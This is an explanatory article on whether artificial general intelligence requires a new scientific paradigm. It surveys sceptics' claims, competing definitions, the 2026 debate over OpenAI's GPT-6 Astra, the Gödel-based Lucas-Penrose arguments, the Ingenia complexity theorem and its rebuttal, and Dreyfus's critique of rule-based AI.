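# Whether artificial general intelligence needs a new scientific paradigm, and whether it could take centuries or never arrive

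## What is being claimed, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. The large AI companies are trying to build one with deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and nearly every other well-known AI system of the past decade. Some researchers and philosophers think deep learning will not produce AGI and that a new scientific idea is needed first. A few of them expect AGI to take centuries, and a few think it will never arrive. Others reply that AGI is close, or that it arrived in 2026.

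### How current systems work

Deep learning is a way of making programs without writing out the rules they follow. An engineer starts with a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers, each layer passing its results to the next. Adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them, determine what the network outputs for a given input. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. To train the network, a computer feeds it an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted answer, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the better direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting skill is spread across the weights and nobody put it there by hand, which is partly why experts can look at the same system and disagree about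 what it has learned.

A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning model trained first to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Most LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, which can draw directly on all the preceding words as it processes each word. Further training turns the model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, go through another round of reinforcement learning. They generate long, step-by-step working before they answer, and training makes the kinds of working that led to good results more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can check the answers.

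Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and weights with broadly the same method. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as all three grow, and the industry has spent heavily on scaling ever since.

### Three separate claims

The most modest sceptical position, the insufficiency claim, is that scaling and refining current deep learning will not produce AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued this for years. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) said that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after roughly half a trillion dollars had been invested. Reasoning models already add a new training method to scaling, so someone could agree with Marcus about pure scaling and still expect the present companies to reach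 AGI by adding a few more such methods.

The long-delay claim is that AGI could be a century or more away. The impossibility claim is that no computer, or no machine built by learning from data, will ever have human-level intelligence.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to the argument that LLMs can never be AGI and that AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. The post grants the premise for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion, because a missing idea may take a century to find or only a few months, and knowing that it is missing does not tell anyone which. Suppose a critic had said in 2023 that chatbots would never become good at hard mathematics just by growing, and that the field needed a new way of training them. The critic could have been right, but the new way of training arrived about a year later, with o1. If no computer can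 ever have human-level intelligence, then a bigger LLM cannot either, and AGI will never arrive. But the limits of LLMs do not show that every computer has the same limits.

Someone can believe that AGI is a long way off without believing that today's methods are insufficient. They might think that these methods would work on a computer a million times larger than any that exists now, but that nobody will build one this century. Predicting that AGI will take three hundred years is also different from predicting that it will never arrive.

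The insufficiency claim is sometimes meant as a warning rather than reassurance. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks LLM researchers have missed a fairly simple "core of intelligence", and he takes the human brain as proof that it exists. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he treats its eventual discovery as terrifying for anyone hoping to govern AI.

### What counts as a new paradigm

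The modern use of "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In Kuhn's sense, a paradigm is first of all a concrete achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a scientific community adopts as its model. Researchers take from it their methods, their standards for a good answer and their sense of which problems are worth working on. Most of the work that follows is "normal science", the solving of puzzles within the paradigm. If enough puzzles remain unsolved, the field may fall into crisis and adopt a different paradigm. Followers of the new paradigm ask different questions, and they and followers of the old one partly misunderstand each other. Kuhn used the term loosely enough that the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 senses of it in the book, and he later tried to clarify them in a postscript.

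By that standard AI has perhaps had one change of paradigm, from symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules and logic, to networks trained on data. Even this is untidy, because neural networks go back to the 1950s and the two camps lived side by side for decades. People in the industry use the word much more freely, for almost any technique that opens a new round of progress. A claim that AGI "needs a new paradigm" can therefore mean very little or a great deal. It helps to set out the possibilities by how much of current practice each would discard:

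- A new training method for the same networks. RLHF, which gave the world chatbots in 2022, was one, and the training of reasoning models was another.
- A new architecture within deep learning, as the transformer was in 2017.
- A hybrid of neural networks and some other machinery. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, describes an early success of this kind: AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and a conventional tree search to explore them.
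- A replacement for neural networks altogether.
- Something that is not learning from data, or not computation at all.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* frames the same issue in terms of ancestry, as a question of how far back the common ancestor of LLMs and AGI lies. Today's chatbots all share a recent common ancestor, while their last common ancestor with other descendants of the simple networks of 1967 is much older. The post argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The inference from the brain is hasty, because artificial networks are a loose simplification of brain tissue, and whether the two are similar enough is part of what the two sides dispute.

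The boundaries on this list are also hard to apply once a system exists. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. When testers gave it unfamiliar puzzle games, it wrote itself notes in a compact symbolic shorthand that recorded the objects, the rules and the planned moves. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A believer in scaling can answer that a trained network produced the shorthand and no programmer designed it. Settling the point would require knowing how OpenAI built the system, and Marcus complained that outsiders knew little about that.

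### Who holds which claim

Several of the best-known sceptics claim only that current methods are not enough for AGI. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks LLMs are the wrong approach but, on the blog post's reading, that the first AGIs may well come from some other kind of deep learning. Marcus wants the hybrid. François Chollet, who created the widely used Keras software for building neural networks, is also in this group. He and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, and in late 2025 its home page still said "New ideas still needed". The physicist David Deutsch asks for a deeper change than any of them, a philosophical account of how minds create explanations, but insists that the laws of physics make AGI possible. In a 2012 essay he thought it plausible that only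 a single idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

When GPT-4 was new, Sublime, a French computer scientist, went further than LeCun by arguing that deep neural networks of any kind, whether they play games, make pictures or chat, are poor candidates for AGI.

Rodney Brooks and Robin Hanson are the main proponents of the view that AGI is a long way off. Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, told an interviewer in 2018 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2200. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, extrapolated from AI's past rate of progress and estimated that AGI would take centuries. His estimate does not depend on any one idea being missing.

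The impossibility claim has a weaker and a stronger version. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and several colleagues say they have proved that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow explosively with the size of the problem. They leave open the possibility that thinking is a form of computation. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject that possibility. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that no mathematical model can capture the human mind, so no computer can reproduce it. The linguist Emily Bender takes a similar but weaker position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls it an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable, but does not prove that they aren't.

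### Performance, learning and physical skill

All of these people are making claims about AGI, and they do not all have the same thing in mind.

Most companies define AGI by performance. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Hanna and Bender (2025) in *The Myth of AGI*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, cites another common definition, which takes as its standard the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system could meet the first definition but not the second, since it might beat people at most paid work and still lack some ability that nearly every adult has. Sublime sets a far higher standard than either, an agent that surpasses the most gifted humans, which makes the case against near-term AGI much easier to make. Hanna and Bender think the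 vagueness is convenient, and that definitions mostly follow the economic interests of whoever offers them.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition builds on Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which raised the concern that developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by using enough training data. A system that had mastered every existing occupation this way, but needed another huge set of examples for each new one, would satisfy OpenAI's charter but not ARC Prize's definition.

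A third group also requires physical competence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the best-known test of this kind, which is whether a machine can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Nursing and plumbing take plenty of intelligence, and a system confined to a screen can do neither. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" could be read as including or excluding physical work.

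### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI exists

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI was already here. In that interview, he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the remark and notes that nobody agrees on what AGI means.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI but left readers to decide, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI avoided the term in its official posts and listed benchmark scores. Brockman's standard was "systems generally smarter than humans", which The Next Web attributes to OpenAI's charter, although the charter's definition is narrower and refers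 to economically valuable work.

Three days later Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He gave no definition this time, and Roytburg noticed that he no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built the OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas. Nvidia had supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web correctly points out that these ties do not make the claim false, but they are a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

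Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had given a fuller and milder view on launch day, before Huang's post. Marcus found the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world and wanted to know above all how robust its new abilities were. Marcus also mentioned a bet made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on ten tasks for AI. As far as Marcus knew, no system had yet managed any of them.

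Forrester, a consultancy, accuses the sceptics of moving the goalposts, since several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The accusation is fair for some of the tasks. Roytburg reports that the list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. But it also includes laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours, which many teenagers can do.

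The best evidence in this dispute comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark puts the player in a puzzle game without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game), which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In the second setup, at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public.

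That is human-level learning efficiency by the foundation's own measure, and ARC Prize said so. It still declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and fully predictable. Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The measure counts moves made inside a game but not the vast training that came before the first move, and the definition does not settle whether that training should count against the model.

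The same model, then, gets a different verdict from each definition:

| Definition of AGI | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools (Forrester) | Met, "barely"; what it learns in a session is lost when the session ends |
| Can create a $1 billion company (Huang, March) | Not shown; an analyst quoted by Roytburg called it "a hypothetical" |
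| Matches a well-educated adult | Not met, according to the economist Basil Halperin, interviewed by Roytburg |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Matched people on the test games; unproven beyond them |
| Also does physical work | Not tested; the launch benchmarks covered mathematics, puzzle games and computer work |

Halperin's evidence was an everyday task he had given to an older model, GPT-5.6. It successfully moved a collection of iTunes playlists to Spotify for him, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

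Whether the insufficiency claim is true also depends on the definition. It is already false under Forrester's definition, because a deep-learning system has met it. If the definition includes physical work, the claim is trivially true of any model that only handles text and images, and the open question is whether the same methods can run a robot. The dispute is hardest to settle under the well-educated adult and ARC Prize definitions, because Astra does some of what they require and nobody has shown that it can do the rest.

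## Theorems said to rule out human-level machines

Two arguments for the impossibility claim start from mathematical theorems. The first, from 1961, uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no computer can do everything a human mind can do. The second, from 2024, uses complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, to argue that nobody can make a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. A theorem would be very strong evidence, because engineering cannot get round it. In both cases, the hard step is getting from the theorem to a claim about real minds and machines.

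### The Gödel argument

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic and construct a sentence, usually written G(F), which amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that it had done so, which is the opposite of G(F), and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), and since this is what G(F) states, G(F) is true.

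J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, thought this showed that minds are not machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in roughly these steps:

1. A computer has only a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. Someone could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the computer puts forward as true is then a theorem of some formal system.
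2. Suppose the mind is such a machine, and call its system F. People can do arithmetic, so F includes arithmetic. Assume too that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F), so the machine cannot put G(F) forward as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. The person can do something that the machine cannot, so the mind is not F. The same reasoning works against any other machine.

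Adding G(F) to the machine as a new axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. Lucas also considered a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel sentences forever, but it still follows a finite rule, so there is a further sentence it cannot prove. He compared the dispute to a game in which someone who believes minds are machines must first name a particular machine, and Lucas then finds a sentence that machine cannot prove.

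Lucas accepted that machines might one day reproduce any given piece of mental behaviour and do many things better than people. He denied only that a single machine could reproduce all of it, and he admitted that the question on which the machine fails is "rather niggling, even trivial". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that if Lucas is right, no machine can have the same cognitive abilities as a human. Even so, a machine could do every paid job in the world without ever asserting its own Gödel sentence. Lucas also left room for artificial minds. If someone built a system so complex that its behaviour no longer followed from the workings of its parts, and it answered the Gödel question correctly, he would call it a mind and not really a machine.

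The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He worded his conclusion more carefully than Lucas, arguing that human mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Penrose infers that conscious understanding depends on a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he expects a future theory of physics to describe it. In a reply to nine commentators on the second book, Penrose (1996) recalled being close to the opposite view until he sat in on a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53 and learned what Gödel had actually proved.

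### Seeing that the system is consistent

The main objection is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that F can prove this conditional statement too. But F cannot prove that F is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the person outdoes the machine only if the person can tell that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of textbook axioms. But Chalmers (1995) observed in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system that captured a mathematician's whole ability might be as complicated as a brain. There is no reason to think that anyone could examine such a system and tell whether it is consistent. If people are consistent machines, they should expect to be unable to see the truth of their own Gödel sentences, and nothing in experience contradicts that.

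Lucas knew of an early form of this objection from the logician Hartley Rogers. He also knew of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people are selective about what they assert, treating their contradictions as mistakes and withdrawing them. He thought a mind could reasonably claim, on informal grounds, to be consistent apart from its mistakes, and that thought would be impossible without that assumption.

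That is a fair defence of trusting one's own reasoning, but the argument also requires the person to trust a particular program, written out on paper, that may or may not describe them. Chalmers argues that nobody could discover by introspection which program they are. They might discover it by studying their brain, but then the knowledge would come from outside. A machine with the same outside information could also conclude, without contradiction, that its Gödel sentence is true.

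Penrose had tried to close this gap in *Shadows of the Mind*. He argued that if F were our system, it would consist of axioms and rules that we could see to be valid, since mathematicians do not rely on rules they find dubious. Chalmers replied that this describes programs that prove theorems in textbook logic, and AI need not work that way. F might be a simulation of an entire brain, or a neural network that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but one of the "rules" might be as complicated as the whole network. Deep learning has made this reply more persuasive than it was in 1995. An LLM's developers can read all of its weights but cannot tell from them which mathematical claims it will accept, let alone whether all of those claims will be true.

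Penrose also asks where such an unfathomable but sound algorithm could have come from. He argues that natural selection would not have favoured an algorithm that could handle advanced set theory, because our remote ancestors had no use for it. He thinks selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a general-purpose learning program could also turn out to be useful for things our ancestors never did, so this argument does not favour Penrose's explanation over the computational one. Engineers might instead produce the algorithm by training or artificial evolution. Penrose grants that the result might be too complicated to understand, but says the engineers would know the procedure that produced it, and one could construct the matching formal system from that procedure. However, one could construct the system without knowing that it is sound. Today's developers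 know their training procedures in detail but cannot vouch for the results.

Some critics said that mathematicians make errors, so no sound system describes them. Penrose replied that the errors are correctable. He is concerned with what mathematicians could see in principle, and he thinks that anyone who doubts that mathematical reasoning is sound, even as an ideal, is doubting the basis of science. Chalmers is willing to grant him this much.

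In his 1996 reply, Penrose allowed that an unknowable algorithm and unsound reasoning are both "logical possibilities", and asked whether they were plausible. That is a reasonable question, but it means his argument no longer rests on a theorem alone. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent machine can prove about itself. Penrose's reasons for thinking that people are not such machines are judgements about evolution and about what mathematical understanding is like.

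### Penrose's second argument

Penrose complained that almost all of his critics had missed the new argument at the centre of *Shadows of the Mind*. This argument does not require anyone to inspect F. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of mathematical proof open to me. I trust those methods, so if I am F, then F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But if I suppose that I am F, I have exactly the resources of F′, and I have just established that sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same reasoning works for any other system.

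Chalmers took this version much more seriously and found none of the usual flaws in it. He eventually concluded that the contradiction comes from assuming we know for certain that we are consistent. Any reasoner that is certain of its own consistency and can think about its own beliefs will contradict itself. The proof uses a sentence S, which reads "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, it would also believe that it believed S, and its beliefs would contradict each other. It is certain that its beliefs are consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so the reasoner now believes S and has contradicted itself. Because this proof doesn't assume that the reasoner is a computer, the contradiction Penrose found is no reason to reject the idea that we are computers. Chalmers would instead give up the certainty of our own consistency.

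Penrose answered that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it limits the kinds of claims it makes. His argument needs only statements that a particular computation will never stop, and S is not one of these. As an example, he described an imaginary system that asserts all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, and so can safely believe in its own soundness. The example works because Penrose stipulates that the system is always right. Human mathematicians would need some independent reason to believe the same of themselves, and whether they could have one if they were programs is the original question. Penrose did not rely only on this argument, and wrote that the simple version had always been good enough for him.

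### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thinking is a form of computation and that a computer could reproduce it in principle. They claim, without appealing to human insight, that finding the right program by learning from data is intractable. In complexity theory, a method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is intractable. At n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

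They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can collect as many examples as needed of what people do in different situations, with no errors or bias in the data. Any method of machine learning is available free of charge, including methods nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves like a human is certain to exist. The engineer's task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, has the following parts:

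- *D* is the distribution from which the examples come. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, and both are strings of ones and zeros. The length of the situations is *n*.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the smaller set of behaviours that a human might show in situation *s*.
- *K* is the maximum length of the program, which stands for the memory available.
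- The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;-\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n)$$

The first term is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction is how often it would do so by picking a behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, chance is 1%, and the program has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). This margin only has to be "non-negligible", which means that for large n it is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. With d = 2 and situations 1,000 bits long, that is one in a million. The learning method only has to succeed with some probability δ(n), which can be just as small.

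The paper deliberately sets the requirement this low. Its argument is that if even this is intractable, then building something that really behaves like a person from messy real data must be at least as hard.

The proof works by linking AI-by-Learning to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, had already shown to be hard. In this problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, each example is a string x of n bits with a label y that is either 0 or 1. Someone guarantees that one of two things is true. Either there is an efficient program of length at most k that predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the second case, no such program is right with probability greater than

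$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}}$$

where δ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. For strings of 10,000 bits and δ = ½, the advantage over a coin toss is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The task is to say which of the two cases holds.

In 2022 Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance, the problem of telling perfect prediction from pure guesswork, is NP-hard. A fast method for solving it would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of famous problems in scheduling, routing and logic. On the standard assumption that those problems have no fast solution, Perfect-vs-Chance has none either. It is hard because a perfect program may exist even when there is no quick way to find it.

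Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right each time, so chance is ½. Set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Give M examples from the distribution and let it produce a program.
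3. Test that program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process many times, though not so many that it becomes slow, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M has a non-negligible chance of finding a better-than-chance program on each attempt, so it will almost certainly find one after enough attempts. If no perfect program exists, no program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the test will show that. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, M cannot exist. This result is called the Ingenia theorem.

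They conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the short run, "say, within the next few decades or so", is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like a substantial part of one such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" that appear human-like only because the tests are not rigorous enough. They argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a quick way to make and join the pieces would also be a quick way to make the whole. They also think the theorem refutes the claim that AGI is inevitable, since nobody can be sure of finding something without a practical method for finding it.

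The figure of a few decades does not come from the mathematics. NP-hardness describes how the work grows as problems get larger without limit. It does not determine how much work is needed at any particular size, and the situations people deal with are finite. The paper also claims that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to reconcile with how well language models perform. If the situation is a passage of human writing and the behaviour is the next word, a random guess has a one in many thousands chance of being right, and language models have beaten that by an enormous margin for years. One could reply that a passage of text is only a small part of a human situation, but the paper applies its result to language as well.

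### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a more basic problem. When the criticised paper introduces AI-by-Learning, *D* stands for the distribution of human behaviour. But the formal statement of AI-by-Learning does not refer to people, and in the proof *D* can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly generate examples.

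Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. One is classifying ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was a standard test for computer vision. If the photographs are treated as situations and the labels as behaviours, every step of the proof still holds, so learning to classify ImageNet would be intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. In case a defender says the network succeeded by luck, Guerzhoy also offers an easy task, learning to tell bright images from dark ones. An image is bright if its average pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, is above 128. The same proof would make learning this intractable too, even though a program only has to average the pixel values and compare the result with 128.

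The mistake lies in the proof's requirements for M. A method for learning to sort images by brightness, for example, may work perfectly on images and fail completely on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. Using it as M in the four-step procedure would give wrong answers, so its existence does not contradict Hirahara's result. In the same way, a method could learn human behaviour without being able to learn everything else. The contradiction arises only if M works on every distribution, and the appendix to the 2024 paper does require M to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof is valid, but it then establishes only that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable pattern, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s.

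This also undermines the reasoning about Ingenia's advantages. Perfect data and a low standard for success make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with arbitrary patterns makes it harder, and nobody has shown that it is easier overall. The theorem therefore puts no lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, their sentences mostly follow grammar, and the scenes they look at contain objects with edges and surfaces. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this condition excludes too little, since a computer can also quickly produce gibberish that no person would write.

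Structure matters because every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, show why such a preference is unavoidable. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises them as showing that all methods of learning from examples perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of seven. Half the rules that fit those seven give the last input a 0, and the other half give it a 1. If all the rules are equally likely, no learner can do better than guess.

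But in the real world they are not equally likely, and a learner whose preferences suit the world can do much better than guess. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. This amounts to assuming that a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears, which is true of photographs. Children, similarly, learn to behave like humans from limited experience because they start with brains that evolution has shaped for it. If learning human behaviour were intractable for every computational method, and thinking is computation, as the paper grants, it would be hard to explain how children do it.

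None of this shows that AGI is possible. Guerzhoy says plainly that nobody may ever find an inductive bias that is good enough, and that a better proof might conceivably exist. It would have to define human behaviour mathematically, which nobody knows how to do, and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. (Landgrebe and Smith do argue from the character of the mind itself, which they describe as a complex system.)

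One might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable, because people can carry out algorithms whose output is impossible to predict without knowing a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do such calculations on paper. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier, and if they don't, the problem is no longer a natural one. Failing to guess the output of someone else's secret code does not make a machine less intelligent than a person, who could not guess it either.

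Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) discusses the risks of using AI in psychological research. When it came out, van Rooij repeated the earlier conclusion in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and that even astronomical resources would not bring them close. This claim is broader than the 2024 one, which was about the next few decades. She cites the earlier research in support, so Guerzhoy's objection applies to this claim too.

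### Problems that are hard only in general

Complexity theorists distinguish between a problem and its instances. "Is this number prime?" is a problem, and "is 91 prime?" is one instance. A result such as NP-hardness concerns the whole problem and usually describes the worst instances. Guerzhoy gives the example of SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard, but a fast method solves every instance in which each condition involves at most two variables. Knowing that a puzzle is an instance of SAT is therefore not enough to tell whether it is difficult.

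The same issue arises in a paper by the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) defines proof discovery as the problem of deciding, for any mathematical statement, whether it follows from accepted axioms. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved results which imply that no program can do this for every statement. A program can check all possible proofs one by one and will eventually find a proof if one exists, but if there is none, the search never ends. Dean and Naibo argue that this theoretical difficulty is a good measure of how hard it is to settle open questions in practice, and conclude that AI will not make the task substantially easier.

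They knew that the questions mathematicians choose to work on might be easier than arbitrary ones, just as numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 have a special quick test for whether they are prime. They called this weak point in their case "of considerable import". They also examined three earlier successes of automated mathematics, including one that used an LLM to help improve a bound in combinatorics, and judged that all three relied on brute-force search. They thought such methods could settle only logically simple statements, roughly those that a single finite example or calculation can establish.

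Dean and Naibo's list of well-known open questions included the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. AI solved the first in September 2026, and a proof of the second, found with AI, followed in November. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about every whole number, so no single example could have established it. Church's and Turing's results still hold, and there are still statements that no program will settle, but those results don't show whether a particular problem, such as either of these two, is among them. Dean and Naibo also say that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people, so even if their argument had worked, it would not have shown that machines must stay below the human level.

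The 2026 proofs do not refute Lucas, because a proof that a computer can check is a derivation in a formal system, and he always accepted that machines could produce those. The proofs are more awkward for Penrose, who wanted to show that computational AI could never lead to an intelligent robot that does mathematics. He can still say that mathematicians can in principle see some truth that a given machine cannot. But he also expected that if a computer lacked genuine understanding, sensitive enough questioning would reveal it, and he would have expected this to happen in research mathematics, among other places.

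## Arguments that a living mind cannot be written as a program

Other critics argue for impossibility, or something close to it, without a theorem. They point out that people and animals constantly deal reasonably well with situations nobody described to them in advance, and argue that no program can do the same. Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early version of this argument in the 1960s, when most AI programs followed hand-written rules. More recent critics also criticize deep learning.

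### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Dreyfus, an American philosopher, criticised symbolic AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He developed the argument in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers in symbolic AI assumed that skilled people, like computer programs, apply rules to stored facts, perhaps unconsciously.

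Dreyfus argued that people must be able to apply some rules without further rules to guide them. For example, the rule "keep a safe distance from the car in front" does not specify what distance is safe. A programmer could add rules about rain, heavy lorries and funeral processions, but those rules also have exceptions, and someone still has to recognise a funeral procession. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever begin, so at some point a person must simply see what to do. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that people can do this because they have bodies, needs and habits, and are already in the middle of some activity. Someone crossing a crowded room to greet a friend, for instance, walks around the chairs without first listing them.

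Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time. Researchers on one project, Cyc, began writing down common sense by hand in 1984 and entered millions of facts and rules without producing anything like general intelligence. Dreyfus also stressed that chess masters see the promising moves at once, while programs had to examine thousands. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without that intuition, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

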